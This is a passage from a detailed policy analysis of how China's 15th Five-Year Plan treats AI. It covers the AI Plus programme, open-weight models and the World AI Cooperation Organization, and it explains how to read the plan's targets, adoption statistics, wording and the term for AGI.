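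The state has more to contribute on data, because it holds so much of it. The Outline calls for a single national register of data resources, text collections for training AI, and high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance. It also promises a system for the "responsible use" of training data, in EUCLERA's translation. The Chinese phrase, *heli shiyong*, means "reasonable use" and is also the usual Chinese term for fair use, the copyright exception that lets people use a work without the owner's permission. This system could therefore be the start of a legal right to train on copyrighted material.

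The AI Plus Opinions leave it uncertain whether developers will have free access to data. They call for copyright rules suited to AI development and the lawful release of content from publicly funded projects, but they also call for officials to explore ways of compensating data owners and sharing revenue with them. Developers can't count on free access until the government issues the actual rules.

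### How the Outline takes up AI Plus

The State Council's AI Plus Opinions, which CSET translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), cover six fields of use and eight kinds of support, from models and data to talent and security. They put the NDRC in charge of coordination. The Outline spreads the support measures across Chapters 12 to 14 and summarizes the six fields in the same order in Box 10. The industry, governance and global examples below come from a People's Daily Online feature, and the others come from Box 10.

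| Field | An example | What the state would do |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models trained on scientific data, to help find new materials | Build research platforms and datasets |
| Industry | A model that adjusts production settings at an asphalt plant in Shandong | Set up test sites and write standards; leave most adoption to firms |
| Consumption | Phones and computers with AI built in | Open AI "experience centres"; leave the products to companies |
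| Well-being | Software that helps doctors at local clinics diagnose patients | Extend its use through the health system |
| Governance | An assistant that answers residents' requests day and night in a Chongqing neighbourhood | Buy and use the systems itself |
| Global cooperation | MAZU, a weather-warning service that more than 50 countries use through the cloud | Negotiate with other governments and offer them services |

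At the asphalt plant, manual operations in the control room fell by more than 80% and the on-site workload by more than a third, according to People's Daily Online. The MAZU service has customised versions in eight countries, with 30 planned within five years. State media chose these as success stories and gave no costs, so the cases are better evidence of which uses officials want than of how common those uses are.

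Box 10 adds electricity-grid control, energy exploration and forecasts of wind and solar output, none of which the Opinions list among their industrial uses. Between the two documents, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued instructions that CSET translated as *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy*. The energy additions therefore probably record work the NDRC had already begun.

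Box 10 omits several items from the Opinions, including AI methods for philosophy and the social sciences, links between AI and the metaverse, and the adoption goals for 2027 and 2030. These items still stand because the Opinions remain in force, and Box 10 has only a few lines for each field. On government use, Chapter 13 stays close to the Opinions and keeps their caution, saying that agencies should adopt large models "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

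The state's most important tool for industry is probably the national pilot base, a test site for the stage between a laboratory demonstration and ordinary commercial use. Chapter 13 calls for these bases, as the Opinions had. Yicai reported that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation, explained their purpose at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Factories in the same industry tend to meet the same obstacles when they adopt AI. A base gathers computing power, models and data to solve those problems once, then helps turn the solution into a standard that other firms can follow. Manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine already have bases under development.

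Wang also said that the NDRC would begin with dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining, jobs at height and disaster relief. It would then draw up detailed plans for key industries and a guide that classifies possible uses. The "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions from MIIT use a more traditional method, selecting 1,000 firms as examples for others. These measures lower the cost of adoption, but firms still have to decide whether AI is worth buying.

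### Support for open-source AI

Chinese documents use "open source" broadly. For large models it usually means open weights, which means the developer publishes the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change the model. The Outline has two sentences on the subject. Chapter 13 calls for an open-source system with better operating mechanisms, and Box 10 calls for open-source technology and communities that are open to the world.

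The AI Plus Opinions are more specific. They support communities that share models, tools and datasets, and they call for ways to assess and reward contributions. Universities, for example, may count open-source work towards a student's credits or a lecturer's record. So the state would mostly reward openness, and neither document obliges a company to release anything. Martin Chorzempa noted in DigiChina that the Outline doesn't stop a developer such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

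Events since March have shown that these sentences settle little. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts warned in July that tighter rules might be near, because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the world's best. Later that month Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source, and some observers took this as the government's answer on whether it would tighten the rules. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness, security and control, and Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security without saying which takes priority. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

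In October the government proposed new export controls that could cover AI models. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could close off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. Then on 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that reaffirmed open weights. But a model that passes the company's review for use through its website won't automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models, presumably to judge how much new capability a release would make available.

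DeepSeek set its own policy, and nothing in the report suggests that officials ordered it. Still, the policy fits Webster's account better than it fits the idea that China has committed to openness. A foreign start-up that builds on a Chinese model can keep the version it downloaded, but Box 10 does not guarantee access to the next one.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Box 10 also gives the government the diplomatic task of promoting the founding of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Outsiders can easily check whether it does so. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, according to Fudan University. The AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 didn't mention it and instead called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a phrase that Box 10 leaves out.

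Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, four months after the legislature approved the Outline. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised its stated purpose as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

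Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. His presence makes open rivalry with the UN less likely for now, although the business news outlet Caixin (2026) described the organisation as independent of the UN system, which might suggest a rival. It is still unclear whether the organisation or the UN will matter more.

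The government has therefore completed one item in Box 10 very quickly. It was among the easier ones, since setting up an organisation needs only willing signatories. Box 10 also calls for countries to write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical norms together, which will be much harder. In August the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance.

### An organising idea, or a tool for upgrading industry?

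Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina that AI has gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation" in the new Outline. Others describe more ordinary aims. In the same collection, Johanna Costigan summarised the official message to companies as a call to upgrade existing industries, expand business uses of AI and use limited computing power efficiently. Gruzer likewise presents AI and robots as ways to raise productivity and modernise traditional sectors as the population ages.

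Triolo's best evidence is in Part Four. Its introduction ties AI Plus to profound changes in how the economy produces things and to revolutionary advances in productivity, and Chapter 13 applies AI to science, industry, culture, welfare and government. The chapters on computing power and data largely support these uses. No other technology in the Outline has a comparable programme across society.

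His description fits the rest of the Outline's industrial policy less well. Chapter 4, on traditional industries such as steel and shipbuilding, and Chapter 6, on services, refer to "digital" and "intelligent" upgrading but never name AI. AI is also absent from the guiding principles and the main objectives, and none of the 20 main indicators measures it. Part Four depends on AI, but if AI were an organising idea for the whole of industrial policy, one would expect it to feature more in Chapters 4 and 6 as well.

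The upgrading account fits Wang's press conference very well, with its mines, pilot bases and industry plans. It is too narrow for the Outline, which also calls for humanoid robots, companionship apps and businesses designed around AI from the start. Chinese commentary on the Opinions usually mentioned both improving traditional industries and creating new ones. Experts and executives in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) expected AI to do both. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, from an Australian think tank, emphasizes the breadth of adoption, which it considers a Chinese strength even while the United States leads in frontier models. Broad adoption describes Box 10 better than "upgrading" does.

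*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a 2026 commentary in Caixin, found the Outline's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models that March. That fits the study of large clusters and the careful approach to government use, but it is a poor description of Chapter 13's call to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial application.

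The Outline's text organises digital policy around AI and treats AI as an important tool in the rest of industrial policy. Triolo's stronger claim might still prove right in practice if ministries favour AI when it competes with other priorities for money, electricity or chips. The Outline doesn't rank AI against those priorities. Its strongest commitment in this area is to "unconventional measures" for chips and basic software, in Chapter 8. China would want both for self-reliance even if AI mattered less.

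## How to read the targets

A percentage and a date in a plan are often no firmer than a verb such as "explore", though readers abroad tend to quote the numbers first because they look firmer. To judge a target, it helps to know whether any official is responsible for meeting it, who measures it, what value it starts from and, if it is a percentage, what it is a percentage of.

The Outline lists its main targets in Box 1 as 20 numbered indicators. None is specific to AI. The closest are the three on innovation, all of which are anticipatory, meaning that the state expects to reach them mainly through firms and markets. The table compares these three with some others.

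| Indicator | 2025 figure | Target for 2030 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% | A "reasonable range", set each year | Anticipatory |
| Growth of research and development (R&D) spending | 9.1% | Above 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | Above 22 | Anticipatory |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% | Anticipatory |
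| Average schooling of working-age people | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
| Five-year cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | 17.7% | 17% | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | About 725 million tonnes | Binding |
| Energy production capacity, in coal equivalent | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes | Binding |

Definitions matter even for these targets. The grain target, for instance, is for the output China can reliably achieve, so one bad harvest wouldn't necessarily mean missing it. The patent office counts any invention patent in a "strategic emerging industry" as high-value, so a company can help meet the patent target with an AI patent that nobody uses. The GDP target is very hard to miss because it has no number.

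### What makes a target binding

Eight of the 20 indicators are binding: schooling, grain, energy and five environmental measures. In Chapter 62 of the Outline, the Chinese government promises to divide these targets among responsible authorities. The English text of that chapter calls the other 12 "indicative", and officials only have to create favourable conditions for them.

Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, shows how officials divide up a binding target. The 12th plan (2011 to 2015) also called for a 17% cut, and the State Council assigned a 19.5% cut to Guangdong, a rich coastal province, and a 10% cut to Tibet. Each provincial government was then accountable for its own target. The Outline has no such procedure for R&D spending. Companies do most of China's research, and a governor can offer a private firm a tax break but can't order it to hire scientists.

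Officials still have reasons to care about anticipatory targets. The NDRC puts the main indicators of both kinds into its annual plans, and every region and department must report to the Party leadership on its progress with the Outline as a whole. GDP growth has long been anticipatory, yet local officials have competed over it for decades. So the label is a guide to formal responsibility, but it doesn't determine how hard officials will try.

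Binding targets are not necessarily ambitious either. The new carbon target is slightly lower than the 17.7% cut the government says it achieved in the previous five years. That cut fell just short of the 14th plan's binding target of 18%, although the Outline counts the plan's main objectives as accomplished. A binding target can also produce strange behaviour near the deadline, as in late 2010, when some local governments cut off electricity to factories to meet an energy-saving target.

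Summaries for foreign readers often leave out the distinction. The International Energy Agency's short summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), lists the 17% carbon cut and the R&D target together without noting that officials are accountable for meeting only one of them. A reader could easily conclude that Beijing is equally committed to both.

### Research spending

The target is for R&D spending to grow by more than 7% a year. Spending grew by 9.1% in 2025. With compounding, growth of 7% a year would make spending about 40% higher in 2030 than in 2025, and growth of 9.1% a year would make it about 55% higher.

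The slower and faster paths differ by a large amount of money. The Outline gives China's GDP as more than 140 trillion yuan and R&D spending as 2.8% of that, or about 3.9 trillion yuan. By 2030, annual spending would reach about 5.5 trillion yuan on the slower path and about 6.1 trillion on the faster one, in 2025 prices. If GDP grew by 5% a year, R&D spending would reach about 3.1% of GDP on the slower path and 3.4% on the faster.

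The target is for growth *above* 7%, with no upper limit, and the 14th plan used the same figure. It is better read as a minimum that planners expect to exceed than as a planned slowdown from 9.1%. Growth would have to slow considerably to miss the target, so a miss would be significant, but meeting it would reveal little about how much the leadership values science.

Planners calculate growth in R&D spending at constant prices, so if prices fall, spending in yuan can grow by less than 7% and still meet the target. The total covers spending "across society", from university physics to a carmaker's work on seats, so it could rise during either a boom in AI research or a decline in it. Tax breaks also give companies a reason to label ordinary costs as research, which would raise the total without producing any new science.

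### The digital share of the economy

Core digital industries are to grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5%. Their share therefore has to rise by 19% (12.5 / 10.5 = 1.19), a larger increase than two percentage points may sound.

The industries have six years to raise their share, because the 10.5% is a 2024 figure. Box 1 prints it in the 2025 column with an asterisk, which marks figures for 2024 according to the note below. To raise their share in time, the industries have to outgrow GDP by about 3% a year. If GDP grew by 5% a year, they would have to grow by about 8%. Counting from 2025 by mistake would leave only five years and give a required lead of about 3.5% a year.

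The numerator is value added, which is what an industry earns from its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Statisticians use it to avoid counting the same thing twice. Officials sometimes use output value instead, which normally includes the cost of inputs, so it can count a component once when its maker sells it and again inside the finished product. For example, China Daily reported that the NDRC expects the output value of six "emerging pillar industries", including chips and aerospace, to grow from nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 trillion in 2030, or about 11% a year. The 10 trillion can't simply be compared with GDP or added to the digital industries' value added.

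The digital share is a crude measure of AI. Core digital industries include electronics factories, telecoms companies, software firms and internet services, so a good year for phone exports would raise the share even if AI made no progress. But if a steel mill uses AI to waste less ore, the gain appears in the steel industry's value added and could slightly lower the digital share. AI Plus is mostly about such uses, so the Outline's most relevant headline indicator could miss much of what the programme achieves.

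Starting values can mislead in other ways. The Outline's first chapter reports that more than 90% of China's surface water met a quality standard called Grade III. Box 1 puts the 2025 figure for the same standard at 80% and sets a target of 85%, so the target calls for cleaner water even though it is below 90%. The Outline doesn't explain why the 90% and 80% figures differ. Most likely officials changed the set of places where they test the water, so a figure from one set can't be the starting value for a target that uses the other.

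The English translation adds some errors. Box 1 gives the energy target as 58 billion tonnes of coal equivalent, ten times the 5.8 billion in Chapter 3. The Chinese figure is probably in units of a hundred million, which translators often mistake for a billion. For unemployment and household income, the translation repeats the indicator's name where the 2025 figure should be. Anyone relying on a number should check it against the Chinese text.

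### How "AI in 90% of the economy" came about

The best-known Chinese AI target comes from the State Council's AI Plus Opinions of August 2025, which set a target for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This target is not in Box 1 or the Outline's summary of AI Plus. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in. China Electronics News (2025) gave connected cars, AI phones and smart-home products as examples. It also added the words "on an optimistic estimate" to the State Council's 70% target.

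The goal doesn't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, households, companies or devices, and it doesn't name anyone to measure it. The list of things to count is also open-ended, because it ends with the Chinese word *deng*, which means "and the like". CSET left that word out of its English version, which makes the goal seem more precise than it is.

These choices can determine whether a target is met. Suppose that from January 2026 every phone sold in China came with an AI agent, and that owners replaced a quarter of all phones each year. By the end of 2027, AI phones would make up 100% of sales but only half of the phones in use. The government could accurately announce either that it had beaten its goal or that it was well short.

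Writers have filled the gap in different ways. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, an analysis of the Opinions, took the 70% to mean the share of people in China for whom AI would become a daily necessity. People's Daily reported in December 2026 that more than 700 million people were using generative AI by mid-2026, an adoption rate of over 50%. Since China has about 1.4 billion people, that rate must be a share of the whole population. Reaching 70% would take about 980 million users, or 280 million more in 18 months. The China Internet Network Information Center had counted 515 million in June 2025, so growth at the recent pace would be just about enough.

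But the 2030 goal doesn't fit this reading well. Ninety percent of the population is about 1.26 billion people, and China had about 1.12 billion internet users in mid-2025. Either the planners had a different group in mind or they chose a round number without working out what it meant. The second is plausible, since no one has been named to measure progress toward the goal.

Other accounts changed what the number describes. Within weeks, Lin (2025) wrote in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article for English readers of the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that AI applications in six priority areas would have more than 70% adoption. This applied the number to whole fields, such as science and government, instead of to devices and agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described a target of deploying applications across 90 percent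 of "wide swaths" of the economy. Futurism's *AI With Chinese Characteristics* left out the devices and agents and described a target usage rate of 90 percent for AI itself.

By March 2026, Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* was reporting a goal to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. It credited the goal to the government work report and the draft five-year plan, China's most authoritative plan. The original goal covered gadgets and software, not the whole economy, and came from a cabinet instruction, which has a lower rank.

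The ambition these writers describe does come from the Opinions. The same passage calls for "broad and deep" integration of AI with all six fields, so MERICS, a German institute that studies China, was fair to describe the goals as "lofty targets for AI integration across China's economy". MERICS also mentioned the devices and agents, although its "ubiquitous deployment by 2035" is firmer than the Opinions, which say only that China will have fully entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and society. The mistake is to apply the 90% to integration rather than to devices and agents. Phone makers and carmakers are adding AI to their products anyway, so China could meet a device goal without much effort from the state. Getting AI into 90% of the economy would be a much bigger task, and nobody has proposed a way to measure it.

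Some provinces and cities have since copied the 90% goal into their own plans, so the problem of the missing denominator has spread.

### Eighty percent of industries or thirty percent of manufacturers?

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported an NDRC figure from late 2026 that put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. A reader could take this to mean that China had beaten its 70% goal for 2027 a year early.

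The NDRC's figure and the goal in the Opinions measure different things. The NDRC uses *shentoulü*, penetration rate, while the Opinions use *pujilü*, which is closer to "adoption rate". English translators often use "penetration rate" for both. More importantly, the NDRC's figure is about industries, while the goal is about devices, agents and similar applications.

It is unclear what the 80% figure measures. Neither Xinhua nor Economic Information Daily, which had used the figure two weeks earlier with examples from factories, farms and services, listed the key industries or gave a method. Press accounts of the NDRC's 3 November news conference, where Wang Ruomeng spoke about AI Plus, don't explain it either. China Daily reported his count of more than 10,000 advanced smart factories but no penetration rate.

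People's Daily may offer a clue to how the 80% was calculated. It gave the figure in the same sentence as another claim, that 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine, had built more than 1,000 AI "scenarios", or specific uses. Those totals match a catalogue of high-value uses that *覆盖1000余个场景 工信部发布人工智能"产业导航图"* (Zhu and Sun, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, says MIIT released in October. If officials counted an industry as penetrated once some of its firms used AI, 17 of the 20 industries would be enough for "over 80%". That would explain the high rate, but it is only a guess. The journalist may have put the two numbers in one sentence simply because both were available.

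MIIT's own figure is much lower and clearer. At a press conference on 26 August 2026, the ministry said that AI covered more than 30% of "above-scale" manufacturers, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026), a report for Korean readers, explained that these are firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. English reports tend to call them "large-scale" firms, but many would count as small businesses elsewhere. The figure excludes China's smallest workshops, which can rarely afford much new software, so the rate for all manufacturers is probably lower.

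The figure is a poor guide to how fast adoption is growing. In March, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that more than 30% of large-scale industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). His ministry was still using "more than 30%" in August. The share might have risen from 30.1% to 39% between the two statements, or hardly at all. Industrial enterprises also normally include mines and power companies, so the statements may not cover the same firms.

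In September, a third body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, released a report on manufacturing with more exact numbers. Ma and Wang (2026) covered it for Xinhua in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*. The report put the adoption rate of AI in "key scenarios" of manufacturing at 34.2% in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier. It also found that 10.6% of above-scale manufacturers were using large AI models to change how they do business.

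| Figure | Who supplied it | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC | "Key industries"; the list and the unit are unclear |
| Over 70% | MIIT | Business uses inside China's top-tier smart factories |
| 34.2% | The research center | "Key scenarios" in manufacturing |
| Over 30% | MIIT | Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan |
| 10.6% | The research center | The same group of manufacturers, but only those using large models |

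All five figures could be correct at once. Even if the NDRC counted firms, its 80% wouldn't strictly contradict MIIT's 30%. Suppose a quarter of above-scale manufacturers belong to key industries and 80% of those use AI. Those firms would add 20 points to the national rate, and only about 13% of the remaining firms would need to use AI to bring it to 30%. If half of the manufacturers belonged to key industries, however, the national rate would be at least 40%, which is hard to reconcile with MIIT's "more than 30%". So an 80% share of firms is possible only if the key industries are a fairly narrow group, or if many of them, such as banking, aren't manufacturing.

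MIIT's 30% is the better figure for judging how far AI has spread through Chinese industry, because an outsider can tell which firms it covers. The 10.6% is better still for the kind of AI behind the current boom, because a factory could plausibly get into the 30% with a camera system that checks welds, a technology much older than today's large models. But none of these numbers measures how much a firm uses AI or whether it benefits. A company that runs one trial on one production line may count the same as one that has rebuilt its whole plant around AI.

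That matters because some firms seem to be adopting AI for the wrong reasons. Experts cited by Zhu and Sun warned of companies blindly following the trend, duplicating one another's projects and struggling to repeat one site's success at another. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that AI is hard to deploy at scale in manufacturing because of cost, the variety of production settings, and strict demands for data and reliability. His description is more consistent with a sector where about a third of firms have started adopting AI than with one where four-fifths have.

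Economic Daily, a state newspaper, printed three of the lower figures on 3 December: more than a third of key scenarios, more than 30% of firms and 10.6% of firms with large models. It dated all three to the end of September, although the research center had given the same 10.6% for the first half of the year. Either the share hadn't changed in three months or the newspaper had put a new date on an old figure.

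Both the NDRC and MIIT have an incentive to report a high rate, because it reflects well on their work. MIIT's 30% figure is somewhat more believable because it is low. The NDRC plans to write a guide to AI uses, Yicai reported, which may provide a better check. If the guide defines which uses count and in which industries, outsiders could begin to test the 80% figure.

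## How to read the wording and compare it with earlier plans

The Outline has no headline target for AI, so most of what it reveals about AI is in the wording. A single sentence seldom reveals much, because the drafters rely on stock phrases. Changes from the previous plan, the 14th (2021 to 2025), are more informative.

Comparisons with earlier plans should use the adopted texts. The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), which delegates received in March, states that the version Xinhua publishes after the vote takes precedence. Some early commentary abroad relied on the draft.

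The tables of contents offer a quick first comparison. The title of the part on science and technology was about innovation-driven development in the 14th plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*) and is about accelerating self-reliance in the 15th. This looks like a real change, and it fits Paul Triolo's point in the DigiChina collection that officials drafted the 14th plan before Washington's sweeping chip controls. The order of the parts is weaker evidence. Technology came before industry in the 14th plan and comes after it in the 15th, but that probably doesn't mean Beijing now cares less about technology.

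### What a word count can show

Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the old one. Both plans have just over 60 chapters, so length doesn't explain the difference. Because ministries compete for space in a five-year plan, the increase is good evidence that planners now give AI much more attention.

In the plan's first 19 chapters, most mentions of AI are in Part Four, on Digital China. The running text of those chapters, excluding the boxes, contains the Chinese word for AI, *rengong zhineng*, 26 times, and 23 of those are in Part Four. Some mentions also carry very little information. Box 10 repeats the name "AI Plus" in its title and in each of its six headings, which adds seven mentions that don't specify any action.

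The number of AI mentions also depends on the language. One sentence in Chapter 12 mentions AI once in Chinese, but EUCLERA's translation has "multimodal AI", "AI agents" and "general AI", because English readers need the extra words. Searching the Chinese text for *rengong zhineng* would also miss most references to humanoid robots, since the usual term for embodied AI leaves out the word for "artificial".

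A more serious problem is that comparing only the two five-year plans makes gradual change look sudden. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by AI Safety in China, found that many of the Outline's formulations repeat the August 2025 AI Plus Opinions almost word for word. It found a real rise in AI's status since the 14th plan but no sharp break with the policy of 2024 and 2025. Identifying what was new in March 2026 therefore requires comparing the Outline with the Opinions as well.

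Readers have disagreed about the plan's tone, too. The Caixin commentary called it "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese developers. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, which Rebecca Arcesati wrote for MERICS shortly before the plan was adopted, described an "all-in embrace of AI". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

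These judgements are less contradictory than they look, because a government can be confident about its position, give AI a great deal of space in its plan and still promise little in each sentence. "Subdued" fairly describes the promises, but not the amount of attention AI gets.

Translation also affects the tone. The Chinese behind "storm heavily fortified positions", the metaphor that Chorzempa highlighted, is probably *gongjian*, which literally means attacking a stronghold. But officials also use the word for the campaign against rural poverty, where EUCLERA's translators wrote only "poverty alleviation". To a Chinese official, it is probably about as warlike as "campaign" is in English. The plan's phrase "fierce international competition" is better evidence of rivalry because it doesn't depend on a worn-out metaphor.

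### A phrase that rose in rank

In the DigiChina collection, Ben Murphy traces one phrase from plan to plan. He found a single call in the 14th plan to strengthen companies as the main force of innovation. In the 15th, drafters repeated similar language and made it the subject of Chapter 10. A plan has a limited number of chapter titles, so this change is harder to dismiss than a rise in the number of mentions.

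The contrast is a little less sharp than Murphy's account suggests, because the 14th plan already had a chapter on companies, Chapter 5, called "Improve enterprises' capacity for technological innovation". The title's focus has shifted from companies' abilities to their position. The text of Chapter 10 supports this reading, because it would give companies that lead state research projects more say over the technical route, the choice of partners and the division of the money.

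Murphy concluded that China's leaders were tacitly admitting a problem. Compared with the United States, far more of China's scientific breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes, which have little reason to turn them into products. He thought the phrase's more prominent place showed that this problem was getting worse. The text supports his claim that the problem exists better than his claim that it is growing. Officials don't usually give a chapter to a problem they have solved, but they might well give one to a problem that an earlier policy was already easing, because they wanted more of that policy. Showing that the problem had grown would require figures on where discoveries are made and who uses them. The problem is probably smaller in AI than elsewhere, since companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of the leading models themselves.

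Commercial spaceflight rose in a similar way. Murphy found one passing mention in the 14th plan, while the 15th lists it among ten new industries, and the government recently issued a national plan for it. It is a stronger case than Chapter 10 because a second document supports it.

### Do the verbs form a scale?

Many analysts treat the verbs in Chinese plans as a scale of commitment, rising from "explore" through "promote" and "accelerate" to "achieve decisive breakthroughs". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats "explore" as a hedge, and Chorzempa saw a resemblance to American enthusiasts for faster AI development in the repeated use of "accelerate".

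One way to test the scale is to look at what else each verb governs in the Outline.

| Verb | An AI task | Another task with the same verb |
|---|---|---|
| Explore (*tansuo*) | Paths to AGI | Spring and autumn breaks for schoolchildren |
| Promote or advance (*tuijin*) | Better model architectures | Reunification with Taiwan |
| Accelerate (*jiakuai*) | Text collections for training AI | The culture industry |
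| Achieve decisive breakthroughs (*qude juedingxing tupo*) | None directly; chips and basic software come closest | Machine tools and biomanufacturing |

The scale fails as a measure of importance because it ranks reunification, one of the Party's central aims, below the culture industry. "Accelerate" is also too common to reveal much. It occurs seven times in the running text of Part Four, which supports Chorzempa's observation, but it also appears in nine of the Outline's 80 part and chapter titles, none of them in Part Four.

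The title of the Digital China part began with "accelerate" in the 14th plan and begins with a phrase meaning "advance in depth" in the 15th. On a strict scale of wording, this would be a demotion, even though the part's AI content multiplied. More likely, officials write of accelerating something in its early years and deepening it once it is under way.

"Explore" also seems to describe the stage of a policy. The state is clearly able to give children a week off school, but the verb means that officials may try the idea in some places before anyone makes it a national rule, and that the state hasn't committed itself to a result. It can even cover things that already exist. The Outline would explore "sandbox regulation", in which companies test products under supervision, but Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that regulators had already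 set up such zones for driverless cars, and that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities.

The scale is most reliable at the top, where the wording is strongest. Chapter 8 calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". Trivium China complained that the plan doesn't explain these measures, and looked for clues in an article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. The article mentioned new policy tools and organisational methods, and cited American and European chip laws as examples of governments using legislation, subsidies and local-content rules. Trivium took this as permission for officials to move faster with a wider range of tools, but noted that none of the March documents openly called for a huge new subsidy programme.

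The plan does use this strongest language for AI once. Chapter 11 uses the same Chinese word for "unconventional", *chaochanggui*, about new university programmes in AI and chips. EUCLERA's translators wrote "unprecedentedly" there, so English readers would probably miss the link.

Verbs are most informative when the drafters used different ones in the same passage. One section of Chapter 12 would accelerate breakthroughs in AI's basic theory, encourage AI agents and explore paths to AGI. The difference between "accelerate" and "explore" is probably meaningful, because the same people were writing about closely related subjects and could have used the stronger verb for both.

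### The half-sentence on AGI

Foreign readers have argued most over the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*". *Tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", and *rengong zhineng* means AI. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the term as "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina, prefers "general-purpose AI". EUCLERA uses "general AI", which could mean either.

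If Costigan is right, officials want AI tools that suit many different uses. Chinese companies already sell such tools, so the clause adds little new. But if Qian is right, China's highest-ranking plan now includes machines with roughly human abilities among its goals.

Some Chinese usage supports Costigan's reading. A June article in China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models, which would be an implausible claim if the term meant human-level machines. A draft call for research proposals under a state AI programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), invited work on the theory of "more general" AI, a phrase that makes generality a matter of degree rather than a threshold.

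The evidence for "AGI" is at least as good. In Kuo's interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET traced the Chinese term to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept as "AGI", which his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

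Qian's best argument comes from the Outline itself. The sentence after the disputed clause promotes *tongyong* large models, the general-purpose models that companies already sell, alongside models for particular industries. If the drafters had meant only general-purpose AI in the disputed clause, they would have been exploring a path to something that they treated as already existing in the next sentence. Qian accepts that "general-purpose" was a safe translation in 2017 but thinks it no longer is.

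That date matters because Trivium China called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the State Council's 2017 AI plan had already used the term, in a passage on mathematical models and theory. Trivium can be right only if the term's meaning changed between the two documents, as Qian believes. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) has the same problem. It quotes the 2017 passage, including the Chinese term, but later asserts that national policy at the time stopped short of using the term.

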